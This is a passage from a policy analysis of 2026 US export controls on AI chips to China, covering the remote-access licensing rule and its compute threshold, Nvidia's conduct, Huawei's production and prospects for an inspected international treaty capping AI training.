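- A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any overseas data centre that it knows will provide a significant volume of computing to firms based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.
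- Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil need a licence, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments.
- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for a designer in certain countries is not a restricted AI chip.
- The AI Diffusion Rule is formally repealed.

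Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. The licence requirement also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after it has received its chips. A check on the chips' location would not reveal these new customers. The bureau threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements.

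One exemption lets data centres keep serving Chinese companies that use the chips for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show people. This may cause trouble because these systems run on the same chips as language models. The bureau would have to know what the customer is doing with the hardware, which is hard to verify from outside.

The affected governments reacted mildly. Singapore said it did not condone companies using their links to Singapore to break other countries' laws. A Thai minister said Thailand did not want to be a hub for shipping such goods to China and would look more closely at data centres. Malaysia had already begun checking whether chips had been re-exported. Such statements are easy to make, but the reaction was still better than the one to the Diffusion Rule, which offended far more countries at once.

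Nvidia stopped its licensed sales to China without a government order. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, told analysts on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China and had left those sales out of its forecasts. The January policy remained in force, and officials could still approve an H200 licence. The company's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was changing its market in major ways. A seller that has lost political protection may restrict itself more than the law requires, but it can resume sales as soon as conditions improve.

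### What the new threshold permits

The rule defines a significant volume of computing as more than 12,000,000 TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In H100s that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

or about $24 million of hardware. It is nearly 50 times the 16 chips that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered.

The threshold looks strict enough for the rule's own purpose, because a Chinese company could not train a frontier model on 760 H100s. At the speed in the Commission's example, those chips do about 3.7 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, so they would take more than 40 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's.

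A customer with 760 H100s, just below the threshold, could train a model that MIRI's treaty would forbid. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 31 days, and one the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro about ten months. As training methods improve, the same chips will be able to train more capable models. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, 760 H100s will be able to do three years from now what takes about 20,000 today. If the first AGI takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train, as assumed earlier, the customer could train one in a year-long run after about four years, unless the bureau had lowered the threshold by then.

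A customer might also spread its work across several companies' data centres. The 12,000,000 TPP is a total for one data centre or for several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. If a developer rented 750 chips from each of ten unrelated companies and joined them with low-communication training, it would have 7,500 chips, but it is doubtful that the definition covers this arrangement. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the method of adding up sites key issues, and suggests that companies consider commenting on them before the public comment period closes in January 2027.

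The repeal of the Diffusion Rule also removed the control on model weights. This changed little in practice, because nobody had enforced that control. But the United States now requires a licence to rent a Chinese company enough chips to train a middling model, while it has no specific export control on the weights of a finished frontier model. Anyone worried about the spread of AGI would want stricter controls on those weights than on the chip rentals.

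### After the rule

According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers have already delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. The firm suggests that Chinese developers may respond by training at home and renting foreign chips only to run their models. It also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, enough power for roughly a million H100s and far above the smuggling estimates for 2024.

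On 30 November Nvidia announced new compliance measures, including the location checks for cloud companies. It said it would apply the licensing rule to data centres worldwide and support efforts in Congress to limit chip transfers (Stepansky's *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026)). Two months earlier it had been lobbying against such limits. Its general position has changed less, and Huang still defends licensed sales as a way to preserve American influence and deny Huawei a protected market, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposes selling China any powerful chips or the equipment to make them (EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026)).

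At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said that he had known since 2024 of a government investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Nvidia later learned that Megaspeed did not want it to look at some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. That was at least 17 months before the government acted. Warren asked why the government had let Nvidia put its profits ahead of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

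Nvidia still has support in the White House. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump telephoned Huang twice during his short absence, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about Huang's return. The committee nevertheless authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

Its chairman, the Republican Tim Scott, had not publicly supported the measures in the defence bill before that day, according to Political Wire. The main measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar Nvidia and other companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, Faisal reports. The restriction is now the administration's decision, and the act would make it law. The H200 is a generation older, so on this account the ban would not cover it.

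### Fragile or resilient

The US government dropped the Diffusion Rule because companies and allies disliked it, allowed H20 sales as part of a trade deal, and approved H200 sales for money and better relations with Beijing. None of these decisions was based on training having become cheaper, although some outside supporters of sales did argue that Chinese developers were managing without the best chips. In Congress, DeepSeek's low-cost success led to demands for tighter controls. Governments can therefore abandon controls for political reasons long before the controls become technically obsolete.

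One argument that the controls are fragile is how easily they changed. Policy reversed direction four times between April 2025 and November 2026. The government cancelled a worldwide regime by press release two days before companies had to comply. The revenue shares also gave it a financial reason to approve sales. If it collected 25% of Nvidia's licensed Hopper revenue, it received about $600 million in one quarter. It returned to stricter controls only after a scandal about one company and its chief executive. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, described that return to Reuters as a pendulum swinging. The controls could loosen again, perhaps at the next summit.

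The same events can also be read more hopefully, as evidence that the controls have enough independent backers to recover after one of them gives way. Washington never repealed the core of the 2022 controls, and it kept the best American chips off the legal Chinese market under two very different presidents. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls, though it came "in fits and starts". In November the Treasury and the National Security Council overruled the Commerce Department, which normally writes the rules, against the interests of one of the world's most valuable companies and in the week of a presidential summit. Congress was also pushing for tighter controls, with support from both parties.

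The United States will probably go on having chip controls, at least while it regards China as a rival. But restoring controls after a lapse can't recall the chips that Nvidia sold in 2026 or the models that Chinese companies trained in Malaysia while the Diffusion Rule went unenforced. An 18-month lapse reduces the lead that a denial regime provides, and it could mean failure for a regime that has to prevent every dangerous training run.

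Slow tightening becomes a more serious problem for compute controls as training costs fall. The bureau took a year to deal with the A800 and H800 and left the H20 on sale even longer. Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad for four years. These were known gaps in a policy that most of Congress supported. At Ho and colleagues' rate, a limit meant to prevent a fixed capability would have to be cut to a third of its level every year, usually with no scandal to prompt the change and with more companies objecting each time. The American government has not yet tightened its controls at close to that rate.

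A statute such as the AI Overwatch Act would be harder to abandon, because a president could not suspend it with a press release, but it would also be slower to adjust. Over the Act's minimum term of 18 months, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about fivefold at the same rate.

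## Whether controls aimed at China help or hinder a regime that binds everyone

The United States keeps its chip controls mainly because it sees China as a rival. A worldwide cap on training would need China's cooperation, since Chinese officials would have to open data centres to inspectors and help enforce the cap on everyone else. The present controls may be creating the tools and the bargaining position that such a treaty would need. But they may also be pushing China to make its own chips and to distrust any scheme for tracking chips.

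### An embargo and a bargain

The Cold War produced an example of each kind of regime. CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was a denial regime that the United States and its allies used from 1950 to 1994 to keep computers, machine tools and other militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc and China. Seventeen governments eventually belonged, and any of them could veto an exception.

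CoCom placed no obligations on the Soviet Union and gave it no benefits, so Soviet leaders had every reason to evade it. They used spies and front companies, and from the late 1960s the Soviet bloc built its own copies of IBM mainframes. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway used false paperwork to sell a Leningrad shipyard equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. The embargo probably helped to keep Soviet computing years behind the West's, as intended, but it gave the West no right to inspect anything the Soviet Union built.

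The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is a bargain. Five states that had already tested nuclear weapons may keep them, and the other members promise never to acquire any and to let international inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, the other members get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament. They also learn that their neighbours are under the same inspection, which may be the most valuable part for many governments. About 190 states have joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and all three built nuclear weapons.

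Nearly every government has signed the NPT, so a state that breaks it has few defenders, and even its friends may help enforce sanctions. CoCom never had that legitimacy outside its membership. Still, the NPT does not bind all its members equally. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest, who have complained about this for decades. MIRI's proposed agreement would be fairer in this respect because the United States and China would stop too, but that also makes it harder to get them to sign.

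| Regime | Who accepts limits | What they get in return | How it treats outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Exporters in member states | A weaker common enemy | Refuses them listed goods |
| US chip controls | Exporters in the United States and some allied countries | A lead over China | Refuse or license chips, depending on the country |
| NPT | States without nuclear weapons, and loosely the five that have them | Civilian nuclear technology and inspected neighbours | Suppliers restrict nuclear exports |
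| MIRI's proposed agreement | All members, including the United States and China | Shared computing for safe uses and a halt by rivals | Denies them chips, with sabotage as a last resort |

The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests that an AI treaty give members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work. Richer members would also give poorer ones technical help and pay part of their costs. The United States and China would do much of the early monitoring, when it is most expensive.

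This offer looks weaker than the NPT's. A supplier can provide a nuclear power station while withholding a bomb, but the abilities that make an AI model useful overlap much more with those that make it dangerous, and the models governments most want are the ones a cap would forbid. The main benefit of joining would therefore be the assurance that rivals had stopped too, which is worth less to a country the more it expects to win the race.

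Western export controls did not prevent the United States and the Soviet Union from negotiating during the Cold War. Their diplomats drafted much of the NPT together while CoCom restricted Western exports to the Soviet bloc, and later agreed limits on missiles and nuclear tests. Export controls also came to support the NPT. After India tested a bomb in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict such exports.

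The precedent is less reassuring for AI because inspectors under a treaty would have to count the same kind of chips that the United States withholds from China. CoCom withheld computers and machine tools, while inspectors under the arms treaties counted missiles and warheads.

### How denial could prepare for a treaty

A treaty is easier to enforce if few countries can make AI chips. When another country learns to copy a step of production, inspectors have another factory to watch and another government has to agree to the treaty. If controls on chip-making equipment slow this spread, a future coalition will have fewer governments to recruit.

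Export controls also lead to tools that a treaty could use. Nvidia's location software exists largely because of smuggling to China. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the American rule of November 2026 requires overseas data centres serving companies in countries such as China, Russia, Iran and Cuba to identify their end users. Treaty inspectors would want the same records, including for data centres in the United States.

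The controls could also give Washington something to trade. It has traded them before, but for other things. In 2025 it allowed the H20 back on sale as part of a deal on rare-earth magnets. An offer to relax the controls may also be losing value. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said in November that there had been "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in a single quarter suggests that demand was higher than he implied, but Beijing plainly does not want to rely on those sales.

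Chip-making machines and high-bandwidth memory would make a more attractive offer, since China has trouble producing either. But selling China the machines would help it build the second supply chain that the controls are supposed to prevent. Memory is the better offer, because the seller can stop deliveries if China breaks the agreement.

Denial also changes which side wants a deal. If the controls hold China back, a freeze becomes more attractive to Beijing and less attractive to Washington, because it would stop the American lead from growing.

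### How denial could get in the way

Chinese developers have turned to domestic chips, as supporters of market access warned they would. By June 2026, the Chinese chip designers Huawei and Cambricon were set to dominate the country's AI server market, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). Analysts expect domestic chips to supply 90% of that market (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*).

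China wanted to make its own chips before the controls. Its 2015 plan, Made in China 2025, called for much more domestic production. But many Chinese companies kept buying American chips because they were better, until the controls took that choice away. The controls therefore seem to have sped up a switch that China might have made anyway.

A ban on finished chips sends customers to Huawei, but a ban on chip-making equipment and memory limits how many chips Huawei can make for them. Someone who hopes for an eventual treaty has a good reason to keep the controls on equipment and memory, even if the ban on finished chips does some harm.

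Distrust caused by the controls may do more lasting damage than lost sales. Beijing already objects to tracking features in Nvidia's chips. If Washington later proposed the same technology for a treaty, Chinese officials would have to believe that the data would no longer be used to enforce the embargo. They would be more likely to accept a system that both countries had designed, that also ran on chips in the United States, and that neither country could use to shut down the other's data centres.

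Chinese policy statements make the same connection between safety and access. The government's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supports international cooperation on AI risks and opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral coercion to disrupt the supply chain. Beijing has since proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. These positions suit a country short of chips, and none commits China to limits on its own training. But they suggest that China would ask for relief from export controls in any serious negotiation.

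### What Chinese factories can make

Both arguments depend on how quickly China is building a second supply chain. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, because its chips are slower and it makes fewer of them. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but think it is unlikely to catch up, because export controls restrict the most important ways it could expand.

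Manufacturing is one of the constraints. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, cannot legally buy ASML's EUV machines. It has to print the finest patterns in several passes with older equipment, which takes longer and spoils more chips.

Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that the two main Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, are booming, but that no Chinese company yet produces high-bandwidth memory in volume. Huawei ships its own version without naming the manufacturer, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much of this memory Huawei can get.

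In September 2026, Huawei nonetheless brought forward the training version of its Ascend 960 chip by nine months, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). Huawei's 2025 roadmap had scheduled the 960 for late 2027, with a speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, roughly that of the H100 Nvidia announced in 2022. The company also described a design for joining a million processors, which would partly make up for slower chips, but admitted that it could not meet demand.

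Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, says that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), though the claim rests on Huawei's own data. Huawei can lead in China while producing very little by world standards, because the American government keeps its main competitor's best chips out. Because of the shortage, extra demand from a chip ban cannot raise Huawei's output much in the short run. The company already has more orders than it can fill, and needs better equipment and more memory.

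So the evidence favours denial if the aim is an American lead. It looks different if the aim is to stop anyone from reaching a fixed capability. Suppose, for illustration, that Nvidia sells 10 million H100-equivalents in a year, so that Huawei makes 400,000. At the speed in the European Commission's example, those would perform

400,000 × (4.9 × 10¹⁴) × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP

in 100 days. That is more than three times what xAI used for Grok 4, and more than the 10²⁷ FLOP assumed in earlier examples for the first AGI. A single developer would not get every chip, but even a tenth of them would be enough for a run 170 times as large as MIRI's limit.

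The 25-fold gap can also be expressed as time. If a Chinese developer had a twenty-fifth of an American one's compute and equally good methods, it would reach a given capability later by

ln(25) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 2.9 years

if the compute needed falls threefold a year, or 1.4 years if it falls tenfold. Bessent thinks China's chip industry is "probably many years behind", but the lag in models has been only months, partly because Chinese developers also use American chips and can learn from American models.

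China's domestic supply chain is too small to overtake Nvidia, but it is already large enough that a treaty would have to account for it. Any cap would need both Chinese and foreign inspectors at SMIC's factories, no matter how well the American controls worked.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. The first meeting, in Beijing, produced no signed agreement on AI (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). Before the second, in Washington in September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi used the visit to urge safeguards and human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026), so their positions were not quite the same.

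At the September meeting, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

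A channel like this could be useful if an AI system escaped or attacked something and each government suspected the other. But Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", which would rule out an inspected cap on training.

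On 16 November the Commerce Department announced its new controls on remote access to chips. Three days later Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he would not allow strong regulations to suppress the technology.

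The official Chinese account is even vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention minimum guardrails or the chip controls. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the leaders' approaches as contrasting.

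More specifically, Bessent said both presidents had agreed that a human should be involved before any major military operation, and that competition over AI would not affect this. This understanding goes further than a 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the new understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). An outsider would also find it very hard to check whether an army had kept to it.

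None of the announced results limits training or provides for counting chips or inspecting data centres. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. The leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the main unfinished business is tariffs. The two governments might eventually use the incident channel to send the notices of large training runs that MIRI suggests as an early step, but neither has agreed to send any.

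The Shenzhen meeting was friendly despite new chip controls, with Xi greeting Trump at the airport, which counts against the claim that such controls make talks impossible. Whether chip controls can coexist with mutual inspection is a harder question, and these meetings did not test it because neither side proposed inspections. The public statements fit the idea that the country behind has more to gain from limits, though Xi has given up nothing by making those statements.

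### States that stay out

Even a treaty that both countries signed would leave some states outside. If one reckless project can cause a catastrophe, a holdout could undo everyone else's restraint. The MIRI Technical Governance Team lists other problems a holdout could cause without building a superintelligence. Researchers might move there, member states might secretly run projects there, and its companies could undercut firms that pay for safety. Each problem would make other governments less willing to join.

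The team answers that a coalition that controls chips, factories and cloud access does not need every country to join. Its members would refuse to sell holdouts AI chips or the equipment for making them, and would stop them from renting computing in monitored data centres. Members could also ban AI services from outside the coalition, impose sanctions and refuse visas. Their citizens could not legally fund, teach or work for a forbidden project anywhere, and would risk arrest if they moved abroad to do so.

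A holdout would then have to rely on its existing chips, which gradually break down. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would look for suspicious projects, and the coalition would respond first with sanctions, then with cyberattacks, and finally by seizing or disabling the hardware. The team cites North Korea, which faced crippling sanctions after leaving the NPT, and Iran, whose nuclear programme other states have repeatedly sabotaged.

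These examples support the claim that a coalition can severely penalize states that stay out. They are weak evidence that it can stop a determined state, because North Korea still got nuclear weapons. The world has lived with that failure for twenty years, but by the team's own reasoning it could not live with even one failure to stop a superintelligence. The coalition would also struggle to threaten a holdout such as Russia, which has few advanced chips but a large nuclear arsenal.

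The argument is strongest if China belongs to the coalition. The team thinks that China, the United States and their close allies could together make it virtually impossible for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art AI chips. This looks right at present, since there is no sign of a third supply chain. Huawei's chip shortage helps a little, because a company that cannot supply its customers at home has few chips to spare for a holdout.

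A Chinese supply chain matters more if China joins a treaty and later leaves. MIRI's agreement would make a departing member give up or disable its large clusters, but a member with its own chip industry could build new ones. A member that depended on imports would be more reluctant to leave because it could not replace its clusters. Each improvement at SMIC and CXMT therefore makes a Chinese promise to stay in a treaty somewhat less secure. American promises already have this problem, since the United States designs most of the world's AI chips and has close ties to the countries that make them.

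Falling training costs could undermine the argument even if the coalition holds together. The team admits that research outside the coalition could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in compute, but expects this to take a state with few chips "many years". A holdout with 20,000 H100s when the treaty begins, which would cost about $620 million at the 2025 price, could perform about 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The compute needed to train an AGI would have to fall about 12-fold from 10²⁷ FLOP for the holdout to train one in that time.

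If the requirement falls threefold a year, this takes 2.2 years. If half of the chips fail every four years and the holdout cannot replace them, its stock shrinks by about 16% a year, but it can still train an AGI after 2.7 years.

If the treaty slows research so that the requirement falls only 1.5-fold a year, the same shrinking stock would instead take nearly 11 years to become sufficient. The team's estimate of "many years" is therefore plausible if the holdout has to find better methods by itself, but too optimistic if researchers elsewhere keep publishing them. Rules against helping a holdout would have to cover papers and open-source code as well as jobs and money, and work in every member country. Denying chips gives the coalition time to find a holdout's project, but how much time depends mostly on whether it can also keep new methods from getting out.
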